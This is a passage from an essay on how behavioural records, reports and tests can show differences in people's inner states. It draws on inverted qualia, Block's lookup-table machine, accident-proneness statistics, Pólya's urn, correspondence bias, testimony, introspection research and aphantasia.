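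A past difference in behaviour can be evidence that two people's inner states are alike. Suppose the convert later goes back to the old ways. He and his brother now both sit through a burn in silence, although only he has ever screamed. His screams are evidence that both of them feel pain, because the brothers have the same kind of body and brain, and the past contrast came from a difference in ideology. An observer who remembers the screams would be wrong to conclude that he feels pain and his brother does not.

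Putnam thinks the X-worlders' pain is testable because someone might decode their brain waves, but he admits that a simple correlation would not be enough. Even if pain in ordinary people always came with a spike in a brain recording, a spike could have almost any cause and might mean something else in an X-worlder. Waves that decode into coherent English would be better evidence, because fewer things could cause them. The observers might still be wrong. Putnam imagines them discovering a second kind of wave, emitted only by X-worlders, that decodes into gloating about how well they have fooled the Earthlings with the first kind. The observers would then have good reason to doubt that the laws they had tested on humans held for X-worlders.

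He therefore proposes a rule of method and does not claim certainty. If a creature is in the same state as a human in pain in every respect known to be relevant, and there is no reason to suspect that anything else is relevant, we should not postulate anything else. The rule is much like Yudkowsky's warning against additional invisibles. Given the rule, an observer can justifiably believe that X-worlders feel pain, but only because a suitable instrument could provide the evidence. The argument does not support belief in a difference that no possible instrument could detect.

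### Colours that change places

Someone wakes up to find that tomatoes look the way grass used to look, and grass the way tomatoes did. The objects are the same, but the qualitative character of the person's experience, or its qualia, has changed. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, points out that other people could discover such a change, because the person would make mistakes about colours and could tell us that everything looked wrong. Even an animal that had learned to respond to objects of one colour could provide evidence, since it might suddenly respond to those of the opposite colour and show surprise when the usual reward failed to come.

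If two people's colours had differed since birth, nothing like this would happen, because both would have learned the word "red" from the same tomatoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* sets out a route from the detectable case to the undetectable one, which it draws from later work by Shoemaker and the philosopher Ned Block:

1. A person's colours could invert overnight, and the person would notice.
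2. If so, the person could relearn the colour words and call tomatoes red again, while remembering that they used to look different.
3. If so, the person could then forget how things used to look, and would behave just as before the inversion.
4. If so, two people could differ in this way from birth, and their behaviour would never show it.

Step 3 closely resembles the case of the two patients. Call the person who went through all this Ann, and let Ben be someone whose colours never changed. A year ago Ann called tomatoes green, and now she and Ben behave alike. Her old mistakes are strong evidence that something in her changed, but much weaker evidence that tomatoes look different to her and Ben today, because that depends on how she recovered. She may have attached the old words to the new experiences, or the experiences themselves may have changed back. In the encyclopedia's version of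 this doubt, the reader imagines being Ann. After the amnesia nothing seems wrong, so perhaps nothing is. Step 2 is open to a similar doubt, because a memory of tomatoes that looked green might be false. Block thinks he can answer such objections.

Human colour vision raises another problem because it is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Someone whose yellow and blue were swapped would therefore judge the most vivid "blues" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellows", and a careful test would reveal the inversion. Shoemaker replies that we can imagine creatures for whom an exact swap is possible, such as people who see only black, white and grey. Some philosophers also reject step 4, because they think it makes no sense to compare one person's experience with another's.

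Shoemaker himself argues that inversion makes no sense if nobody could detect it even within one person. If a felt quality had no effect on what a person believes, remembers or does, even that person would not know about it, so it could not be what ordinary people are talking about when they say how things look to them. He denies that this reasoning is verificationist, because it assumes that nobody can *know* about a feature without effects, rather than that claims about such a feature are meaningless.

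The four steps therefore establish the possibility of a hidden difference only if Ann could relearn the words and forget the past without any further change in how things look to her. To believe that the difference is actual, an observer would also need to know what made it persist. Suppose a surgeon caused the inversion by crossing some fibres in Ann's optic nerve, and the fibres are still crossed, so that she indisputably differs from Ben physically. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, would expect Ann's old experiences to return once all the old causes and effects were back. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the signals in the nerve would expect them to stay inverted. Both accept the same record and the same facts about the fibres, but they disagree about the law that determines what Ann experiences.

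### Two coffee tasters

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, argues that Ann could not have known which of them was right, even if she had kept her memory. His best-known case is about Chase and Sanborn, who taste coffee for Maxwell House. Both loved the coffee when they started, about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but his standards have changed because he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the nerves behind them, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

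Either man could be wrong. Chase's experience may have changed too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have risen without his knowledge, so that he remembers the old coffee as better than it was, much as adults remember a childhood treehouse as bigger. Or each man's experience and standards may both have changed a little.

Dennett grants that tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, his memory of a taste from six years ago deserves little trust. If physiologists find a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, that supports his account. But a behavioural test measures only the combined result of how the coffee tastes and how the man reacts to the taste. It can therefore favour one extreme over the other, but it cannot distinguish a case in which the taste has changed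 slightly from one in which the taste is the same and the man's standards have shifted a little further.

Sometimes no test could distinguish two hypotheses about someone's inner state. Dennett imagines a surgeon crossing the connections from Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty to him. Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test as well as he did before the operation. Physiologists then discover the exact adjustment responsible, which is in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still taste salty to Chase, who no longer notices because his memories of sugar have changed to match. Or the comparison may come before the experience, so that the adjustment has made sugar taste sweet again. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, physiology and sincere reports, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

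Since the 1890s, psychologists have studied a similar case in real people, who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down. After several days the wearers adapt remarkably well. Have they turned the picture the right way up again, or adjusted the rest of the mind to the upside-down picture? Dennett sees no reason to insist that this question must have an answer, and he thinks the same about the sugar case. He denies that there are qualia in the traditional sense, meaning properties of experience that their owner knows directly and that are distinct from every reaction to them.

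His argument shows that Chase has no special authority about whether his experience has changed, if memory is his only link to how things used to taste. The claim that physiology cannot help either depends on the assumption that no independently supported theory will ever show at what point in the process experience arises. Even if that assumption is correct, the conclusion that neither story is true requires a premise like the verificationist's, because one of them might be true without anyone being able to know which.

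Who is right about that hardly matters to an observer who compares Chase with a man who never had the operation. The record justifies the belief that the two men differ in their wiring and in how their memories work, but not the belief that sugar tastes different to them, which would be a further hidden difference.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the conversation so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, because there would be too many conversations to store. If a person could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁹⁰ sequences of remarks,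 while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine is possible in principle.

He concludes that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour, or even in dispositions to behave. For an hour, the machine would reply sensibly to anything, but only by searching a table, which requires no understanding of the conversation. So a system can have every disposition that an intelligent speaker has over that hour and still not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how the system produces its replies. A behaviourist can deny that the search lacks understanding and call the machine intelligent, perhaps because our intuitions about small tables are a poor guide to one larger than the universe. Everyone else has to accept that two systems may converse equally well for an hour and differ greatly inside.

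In another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky replied to this kind of case by asking where the table came from. A ten-word reply drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10⁴⁰ possible strings, nearly all of them nonsense, so nobody fills a table with good answers by luck. Something must have worked the answers out, and the obvious candidate is people who thought about what they would say. Good conversation from a closed box is therefore very good evidence that conscious people were among its causes, though not necessarily inside the box. Block would not object, since he credits the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers. Putnam made a similar point about decoded brain waves, that coherent English is too improbable to be an accident.

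The reply depends on the assumption that only a mind, or something that copied one, could have produced so many good answers. If that is right, we can infer something about the machine's history from its behaviour, but the behaviour alone doesn't settle what is inside it now. Knowing the history can help settle that. For example, anyone who learns that programmers spent ages compiling a list and then sealed it in the box knows what the box contains without asking it anything.

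A less complete history can also help. Suppose two closed boxes converse equally well today, and both end every conversation politely after fifty minutes. A year ago, before they had this limit, one of them always stopped after exactly an hour, in the middle of a sentence, while the other carried on. A lookup table would stop like this when it ran out of entries, say with a probability of 90 per cent, whereas a box that worked out its replies would do so perhaps 1 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 in favour of a table, and no conversation that either box now allows could provide this evidence. If the engineers only added a timer when they introduced the limit, the boxes still differ as much as they did a year ago. If they also put the same new machinery in both, the old silence is no longer evidence of what is inside.

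## Behavioural records: luck, original difference or effect of the past

The two boxes were an easy case because the example gave the probability that each kind would stop in mid-sentence. With people, an observer has to estimate such probabilities from records. Suppose two women work at the same factory bench, and over five weeks one has three accidents and the other has none. The difference may be due to chance. The women may also have differed from the start, perhaps because one has poorer eyesight. Or they may have been alike until one had an accident through bad luck, which shook her nerves and made another accident more likely.

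Poor eyesight and shaken nerves are both differences in inner state, so an observer who only wants to know whether the women differ now has to rule out chance but doesn't need to know how the difference arose. Anyone who wants to remove the difference, or to know how long it will last, also needs to know its cause.

### Accidents in a shell factory

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, looked for a way to tell these explanations apart. They complained that doctors inferred immunity merely from the rarity of second attacks of a disease, without working out how rare second attacks would be even if the first gave no immunity. If 1 person in 100 catches a disease each year purely by chance, only 1 in 10,000 will catch it in both of two given years.

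To find out what chance alone would produce, they divided the period into a great many tiny intervals. In each interval every worker has the same tiny probability of an accident, whatever has happened to her before. The proportion of workers with k accidents then follows the Poisson distribution,

e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the average number of accidents per worker. The table compares this with five weeks of records from women making six-inch explosive shells. (The heading in the original gives 648 women, but the rows add up to 647.)

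| Accidents | Women observed | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risks varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The women had 301 accidents between them, so λ is about 0.465. If their risks had been equal, about 8 women would have been expected to have three or more accidents, but 26 did. More women than expected also had none. Greenwood and Yule called the odds against so large a mismatch "very great", so chance alone is a poor explanation of these records.

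For the last column they assumed that each woman has her own constant liability to accidents, and that these liabilities follow a skewed curve with two adjustable constants, r and c. The average liability is r/c, and the proportion of women with no accidents is (c/(c + 1))^r. With r at about 0.96 and c at about 2.06, the curve matches the average and spread of the observed numbers. If this account were true, a mismatch at least as large as the one in the table would occur about 29 per cent of the time, so the fit is good. It was also reasonably good across 14 sets of factory data.

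Greenwood and Yule knew that a good fit was weaker support than it looked. They had picked the curve because it made the arithmetic easy, and admitted that no objective evidence favoured it over countless others. They had also tried a scheme in which balls (accidents) fall into pigeonholes (workers), and a hole that has received one ball is more likely to receive another. Since the number of balls is fixed, an accident to one worker makes all her colleagues safer, which they called absurd. The scheme still fitted the records of 584 workers in another shell shop quite well.

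They did not rule out that accidents cause further accidents, and thought both factors were no doubt at work. They derived equations for this effect too, but these were so laborious to use that they fitted them to only a few sets of data. One simplified version, in which only the first accident changes a worker's risk, fitted the records of 750 workers in a shrapnel shop poorly. It predicted that 260 of them would have exactly one accident, but 294 did. This is evidence against one kind of after-effect in one shop, and either explanation could still account for the shell workers' records.

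### What the same women would do next

If the varying-risk account is right, it also implies what to expect in the following five weeks. A woman who has had k accidents should on average have

(r + k) / (c + 1)

more. That is about 0.31 for a woman with none so far and 1.29 for a woman with three. The woman with three accidents is therefore a considerably worse risk than her neighbour at the bench, though not nearly as bad as her record suggests.

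Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with extreme records usually owe them partly to luck, and the luck does not carry over. The 26 women with three or more accidents had 85 between them. The formula predicts about 36 for the same women in the next five weeks, even if nobody intervenes. A manager who sent all 26 on a safety course would see their accidents fall by more than half and might well credit the course. The 447 women who had no accidents in the first period would have about 140 in the second, and might seem to have grown careless.

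If chance alone explained their records, those 26 women would have only about 12 accidents between them in the next period, the same average per person as everyone else. The useful comparison is therefore between the later behaviour of people with bad records and that of people with good ones. Comparing the same people before and after does not separate luck from change.

The formula's assumptions also let us calculate the probability that one particular woman has a higher liability than another. If the first has had three accidents and the second none, the probability is about 94 per cent. It falls to about 75 per cent if the first has had only one accident and the second none, and it is 50 per cent for two women about whom the observer knows nothing. A single accident, like a single flinch, is quite weak evidence of a difference.

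### An urn and a coin

The mathematician George Pólya devised a simple model of events that make similar events more likely. In its smallest version, an urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw has a 2/3 chance of being red.

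The urn can be compared with a coin that has a red face, a black face and a fixed but unknown bias. Every bias from "never red" to "always red" is equally likely, so the chance of red on the first toss is 1/2. If p is the coin's chance of landing red, the chance of two reds in the first two tosses is the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. After one red, the chance of another is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, the same as for the urn. With a coin known to be fair, it would still be 1/2.

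The agreement continues however long the experiment lasts. For both the urn and the unknown coin, the probability of any particular sequence with a reds and b blacks is

a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. For the urn, red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so does black, red, red. A run of ten reds has probability 1/11 for both the urn and the unknown coin, but only 1/1,024 for a fair coin. The run therefore favours the urn over the fair coin by a likelihood ratio of about 93. The ratio between the urn and the unknown coin is 1, however long the run.

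If the first draw from two urns of this kind is red from one and black from the other, the urns now differ, although they began exactly alike. One holds two reds and a black, and the other holds two blacks and a red. If two coins of unknown bias landed on different colours, their biases already differed before the toss, and there is a 5/6 chance that the coin that showed red has the stronger bias towards red. Two fair coins that landed on different colours don't differ at all.

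One draw from each device produces a contrast half the time in all three cases, so a single contrast doesn't help an observer tell which case it is. With repeated draws, the observer can identify the fair coins, but telling urns from unknown coins requires evidence other than more draws of the same kind.

### When accidents might cause accidents

In 1943 the mathematician William Feller published the result that if accidents make further accidents more likely, in the way that draws do in Pólya's urn, the numbers of accidents follow exactly the distribution that Greenwood and Yule had derived from fixed differences. As with the urn and the coin, the distribution of the shell workers' accidents therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Feller's later paper *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* credits this result to Ove Lundberg, who had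 applied Pólya's model to accident and sickness statistics.

The reason is easiest to see from the rate at which a worker has accidents. Choose the unit of time so that workers average one accident per unit. In the continuous version of Pólya's model all workers start alike, and a worker who has had k accidents by time t has further ones at the rate

(1 + dk) / (1 + dt)

where d measures the strength of the contagion. Each accident raises the rate, and time brings it down. In Greenwood and Yule's model no worker's rate ever changes. But workers who have had many accidents are more often the ones with high liabilities, and the average liability of those with k accidents by time t is (r + k)/(c + t). In these units the average liability r/c is 1, so r and c are equal. Setting both to 1/d turns one formula into the other. At every moment, then, workers with a given record have the same chance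 of another accident on either model. Even a diary with the date of every accident could not separate the two.

Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalled that his group had data on the accidents of London bus drivers and two models that seemed opposed. In one, drivers differ and past accidents have no effect. In the other, drivers are "born equal", accidents affect later risk, and the accident rate falls with time because growing experience may make drivers safer. The two models give the same distribution, so the group could not tell from the bus data which was true, a problem Neyman called non-identifiability. He had expected the distributions to be very different.

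Feller thought that none of the distributions then in use justified concluding that a phenomenon was contagious. In his example, goals in football are spread over games as if each goal made another more likely, but the same pattern would appear if teams merely differed in skill. He suspected that both effects were usually present.

Some kinds of after-effect can still be detected despite his result. Suppose an accident leaves a worker shaken for a few days and then has no further effect. Second accidents would cluster soon after first ones, whereas a worker with a constant liability in constant conditions would have accidents scattered evenly over the period. A record with dates could show this clustering, but a table of totals like the one from the shell factory might not.

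The ambiguity does not matter for predicting accidents as long as nobody interferes, because the two models then give the same predictions. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, mention employers who filled dangerous jobs only with people who had had few or no accidents, and insurers who adjusted premiums to people's records. Both were predicting accidents, which is a separate matter from whether it is fair to treat people this way.

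Bates and Neyman proposed predicting pilots' serious accidents from their minor ones, because a pilot's first serious accident is often the last, and a record of serious accidents therefore comes too late to be useful. If each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of their expected number of serious ones, the prediction depends only on the total number of minor accidents, not on their kinds. Bates and Neyman doubted that this assumption could ever hold exactly. It fitted several sets of data surprisingly well, but none of their data compared minor accidents with later serious ones. Observers who treat one kind of behaviour as a sign of a disposition to another often lack such a comparison.

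An employer who wants to prevent accidents has to know which model is right. Moving accident-prone workers to safer work makes sense if they differed from the start, but if a first accident makes people more likely to have another, it would be better to help them recover from it. *Accident Proneness* (Kemp and Kemp, 2005) reports that attempts to identify the right model in order to reduce accidents have been largely ineffective.

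### Changing the past on purpose

An experimenter can tell the urn from the unknown coin by setting the first result instead of waiting for it. If she adds a red ball to a fresh urn without drawing, the chance that the next ball is red becomes 2/3. If she places a fresh coin red side up, its chance of landing red on the next toss is still 1/2, because a result that someone has arranged is no evidence of the coin's bias. With 100 fresh urns and 100 fresh coins treated this way, about 67 urns and 50 coins would then give red, and chance would rarely eliminate that difference.

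If someone draws red from the urn and then takes the extra ball out, the chance of red goes back to 1/2. The coin can't be reset in this way, because its first toss didn't change it.

Economists face the same problem when they study unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later, either because they differ from other people in some lasting way or because unemployment itself damages their prospects. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman called the lasting differences "heterogeneity" and the effect of past unemployment "state dependence".

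Researchers cannot ethically make people unemployed at random, but they can randomly assign periods of unemployment to fictitious job applicants. For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 invented CVs to some 3,000 employers with vacancies in the United States, and chose at random how long each applicant had been out of work. About 7 per cent of applicants unemployed for one month received a call back, compared with about 4 per cent of those unemployed for eight months. Because the length of unemployment was random, heterogeneity cannot explain the gap. The experiment measured invitations rather than jobs, so we cannot tell from it how much of the persistence of unemployment is due to state dependence.

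The result also makes it harder to infer an inner state from a record. The applicants were invented, so they had no skills or morale to lose, and their past affected only how employers treated them. The effect was stronger where jobs were plentiful, which makes sense if employers assume that anyone who stays unemployed when work is easy to find must have something wrong with them. Employers who read a gap in a CV as a sign of an original difference can, by rejecting the applicant, lengthen the gap that the next employer sees. Two real applicants who began with equal ability might therefore end up with very different records, and the contrast would be weak evidence that they differ in ability now.

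### How people read records

Those employers had at least some reason for suspicion. Psychologists have also studied how people interpret behaviour that they know was not produced by the person's own inclination. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) had American students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour). Readers who believed that the writer had chosen the side gave average estimates of 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro one. The averages were 44.1 and 22.9 among other readers, who were told that the writer had had no choice.

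The readers partly allowed for the instruction, since the gap shrank from about 42 points to about 21. But if everyone writes what their instructor asks for, the side an essay takes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the estimates at all. Psychologists use the term "correspondence bias" for this tendency to read behaviour as a sign of a matching inner state even when the situation accounts for it.

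Part of the gap may be reasonable. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" Is Rational in an Uncertain World*, argue that observers seldom know exactly how strong the pressure of a situation was, and that when unsure they should still attribute some of the behaviour to the person's attitude. As a rough calculation, suppose a reader initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that the writer supports Castro, and would move to 95 per cent after a freely chosen pro-Castro essay. A reader who moves half as far for an assigned essay ends at 72.5 per cent, which is justified only if supporters are about 2.6 times as likely as opponents to write it. If supporters always comply, about 62 per cent of opponents would have to refuse, which is hard to believe of students in a course. The readers may have relied on something else, such as how convincing the arguments were, because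 a believer might be expected to argue the case better.

The size of the bias depends on the observer and on what the observer has in mind. In *Situational Salience and Cultural Differences in the Correspondence Bias and Actor-Observer Bias* (1998), Choi and Nisbett gave Korean and American students a similar task with essays on capital punishment. Both groups inferred attitudes from assigned essays. Some participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves, using arguments that the experimenters supplied. The Koreans who did this drew much weaker conclusions about the other writer, while it made little difference to the Americans. So the bias is not limited to Americans, but it is more persistent in some groups than in others, and at least some people correct it once they have felt the pressure themselves.

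The readers were wrong to infer different causes in the writers from their different essays, because the writers had received different instructions. The inference is much safer when the input is the same, and even young children make it. In *The Blicket Within*, Sobel and colleagues (2007) showed preschoolers some blocks and a machine that lit up when certain blocks were placed on it. The children then saw what was inside one block and had to say which other block had the same thing inside. Four-year-olds tended to choose a block that had the same effect on the machine, even if another looked more like the first. Three-year-olds did so less reliably.

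The four-year-olds had good grounds for their answer, because the machine was the same for every block and nobody had altered the blocks before asking the question. The observer of the two patients cannot be sure that nothing altered them after the flinch.

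## What reports about inner states add

People learn about most past behaviour from witnesses. An anaesthetist who takes over halfway through an operation, for example, has to rely on the nurse to know which patient flinched earlier. A patient may also wake up and report that the needle hurt. A camera or a second witness can often confirm what the nurse saw, but there may be no other evidence of the patient's pain.

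### A flinch at second hand

With the invented numbers for the two patients (a prior of 0.2, and a contrast with a probability of 0.8 if they differed in depth and 0.1 if not), an observer who saw the contrast ended at 0.67. Now suppose the observer only hears about it. The nurse reports a contrast with a probability of 0.9 if there was one and 0.2 if there was not, perhaps after mistaking a twitch for a flinch. The probability of the report is then

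(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76

if the patients differed in depth, and

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.27

if they did not. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 2.8, and the probability of a difference is now only 0.41.

The nurse's false alarms weaken the reports as evidence more than missed contrasts do. When the patients are equally deep, real contrasts are rare, so two thirds of the nurse's reports of a contrast would be mistaken. If the nurse never missed a contrast but raised as many false alarms as before, the probability would rise only to 0.43. If the nurse missed as many contrasts as before but raised false alarms only 2 per cent of the time, it would rise to 0.63.

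Each retelling weakens the evidence. If the nurse tells a colleague who passes the story on with the same error rates, the probability falls to 0.32. A second witness who saw the patients independently would raise it to 0.58. No number of such witnesses can raise it above 0.67, because they can establish only that the contrast happened.

### Does trust need evidence?

We need some basis for the figures 0.9 and 0.2. Reductionists about testimony think that a hearer needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to consider a speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tend to tell the truth, while others ask for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what we are told unless we have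 a reason to doubt it. They argue that otherwise a traveller could hardly learn the way to a hotel from a stranger.

Critics of non-reductionism think it permits gullibility. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt it, but no reason to believe it either. Critics of reductionism reply that young children learn a great deal from their parents but have had little chance to check whether their parents are reliable.

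Young children keep track of who gets things wrong. In experiments by Melissa Koenig, Paul Harris and colleagues, preschoolers watched two people name familiar objects. One named them correctly, and the other named them wrongly, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The two then gave different names to an object the child had never seen. Koenig and Harris reported in 2005 that four-year-olds tended to ask the accurate speaker and accept that speaker's answer. Three-year-olds did not do so reliably, but they preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted not knowing them. In a 2007 study, four-year-olds still preferred a speaker who had been right three times in four to one who had been right once in four. Three-year-olds showed a preference only if one of the speakers had made no mistakes.

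By the age of four, children have at least a rough version of the evidence that reductionists ask for. But the results also fit the rival view, that children trust everyone at first and stop trusting speakers who make mistakes. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether a child's trust was justified before the child had any record of the speaker's accuracy, and no experiment on whom children trust can show that.

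### Taking someone's word about their own mind

Knowledge of other minds raises a special difficulty. Gomes, in *Testimony and Other Minds*, argues that testimony can be a "basic" source of such knowledge, which means that it doesn't owe its standing to perception or inference. We know that a friend is fed up with work because she told us. Several philosophers have thought that this cannot be basic, for the following reason:

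1. To learn something from a speaker's testimony, I must take her words to express thoughts.
2. To do that, I must know that she is a thinker.
3. So testimony about minds presupposes knowledge of another mind, and cannot be where such knowledge begins.

Gomes accepts the first two steps but not the conclusion. Someone who sees a pig in the garden thereby knows both that there is a pig and that they are seeing something. They need the second bit of knowledge, but they don't need to have acquired it beforehand from another source. In the same way, we can learn both that Priya is tired and that she is a thinker by hearing that she is tired. Gomes concedes that some people will find this circular.

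Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, replies that the argument works only if testimony resembles perception. On a rival account, a speaker who tells us something gives us an assurance, so we have to recognise that she *intends* to inform us, which is already knowledge of her mind. Parrott thinks this knowledge comes from expressive behaviour, such as smiles and cries of pain. On his account, part of what makes behaviour expressive is that it happens while the person is in the state it expresses. A real cry of pain therefore guarantees pain at that moment, but not an hour later. An observer who cannot tell a real cry from a pretended one may not know which they have heard.

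Whether or not trusting a report requires prior evidence, the report helps an observer tell two inner states apart only if it depends on the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on other minds describes a similar condition, proposed by Fred Dretske, for seeing that somebody is angry. Sally can see that Tom is angry only if, in the circumstances, he would not look angry to her unless he was. Reports can meet this kind of condition to different degrees. "It hurts" is strong evidence of pain if people in pain usually say it and people without pain rarely do. If a patient says "I'm fine" out of politeness however they feel, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the report is no evidence that they feel fine.

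### Explaining a choice of stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's explanations of their own behaviour often fail this condition. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

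In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the hints raised the share of intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent or they liked the box.

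Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's reports of what influenced their judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. They rated the applicant and reported how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The reports and guesses were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, both were accurate. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they did something usually apply a theory about what would make anyone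 do it. When that theory is right, their reports are accurate, but no more so than a stranger's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would influence a choice. They also granted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not rule out accurate reports.

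Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the data do not hold up when analysed for "demand characteristics", the cues in an experiment that suggest which answers the experimenter expects. Their objection to the comparison with outsiders has some merit, since two people can agree because both are right. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had already reanalysed the study of the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

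Other critics think that Nisbett and Wilson asked the wrong question. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers in the stocking study about its causes. The position of a pair of stockings on a table is a fact about the world, and a shopper could be well aware of comparing fabrics without knowing that the position affected the comparison. The paper also argues that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning and looking back. The timing of a report matters too. In a 1989 study of several tasks, people who described their thinking afterwards forgot or made up a substantial part of it.

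More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants in five studies choose between options that differed in several respects, as homes to rent do, and then say how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer from the choices how each person had weighed the options, and compared this with the person's account. Morris presents the work as evidence that people can introspect on the processes behind their choices. This need not contradict the stocking study. Someone choosing a flat knows to weigh rent and light, but hardly anyone would think of weighing the position of a stocking. The condition therefore has to be checked for each kind of report. "It hurts" may depend closely on the speaker's state even if "I chose this pair for its weave" does not.

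### People who say they have no mental images

When asked to picture an apple, most people say they see something like one, but some say they see nothing. Francis Galton reported similar answers in 1880, after asking people to picture their breakfast table. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described 21 people who said they had never been able to form visual images, and named the condition aphantasia. The difference was then known mainly from what people said, so a sceptic could suspect that everyone had the same experience but described it differently.

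An earlier patient of Zeman's, known as MX, is closer to the main question because he had changed. He said that his once vivid mental images had disappeared after a heart procedure, but he still did normally on standard tests of visual memory and imagery. Anyone who had only his scores would have had no reason to suspect that he differed from other people or from his former self.

Researchers have since looked for effects of imagery that are harder to fake. If each eye receives a different picture, people usually see one picture and then the other rather than a mixture, which psychologists call binocular rivalry. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson (2018) asked 15 people with aphantasia to try to imagine either a red or a green pattern before the two patterns appeared. How often the pattern they tried to imagine appeared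 first did not differ reliably from chance, or 50 per cent. In a comparison group of about 200 people from the general population, imagining a pattern did make it more likely to appear first. But some members of that group also scored close to 50 per cent, so a single person's score is weak evidence about that person's imagery.

In 2021 Wicken, Keogh and Pearson measured sweating through the electrical conductance of the skin while people sat in the dark and read frightening stories, such as one about a plane about to crash. Conductance rose in 24 people with ordinary imagery but stayed almost flat in 22 people with aphantasia. Frightening photographs affected both groups alike, so the group with aphantasia was not simply less fearful. They may still have found the stories less absorbing for some reason other than a lack of mental images.

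A third test used pupil size. Pupils shrink in bright light, and in most people they also shrink a little when the person imagines something bright. Lachlan Kay and colleagues (2022) found this effect in 42 people with ordinary imagery but not in 18 people with aphantasia. In both groups, pupils widened, a sign of mental effort, when people had to imagine four shapes instead of one. This suggests that the people with aphantasia were trying to form images, even though they believed they had none.

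People who say "I see nothing" also differ from others in rivalry, sweating and pupil size, which would be odd if the phrase were only a way of talking. The three measures have different weaknesses, so one mistake is unlikely to explain all three results. But the groups were small, and Pearson took part in all three studies. Confirmation by unconnected laboratories would strengthen the evidence more than a fourth measure from the same laboratory.

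A newer result makes it less clear what the difference is. In 2025 Chang and colleagues reported that activity in the early visual areas of people with aphantasia still carried information about which pattern they were trying to imagine, although it did not resemble the activity when they saw the pattern. These people may form images without being conscious of them, or the activity may not be an image at all. Either way, the reports and measurements support the belief that people with aphantasia differ inside from other people more strongly than they support any particular account of what is missing.

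### Dalton's eyes

The chemist John Dalton described his own colour vision to a Manchester society in 1794. The part of the spectrum that other people called red looked to him like little more than a shade, while orange, yellow and green looked like different strengths of yellow. A pink geranium looked blue to him by day and red by candlelight. His friends saw no such change, but his brother did.

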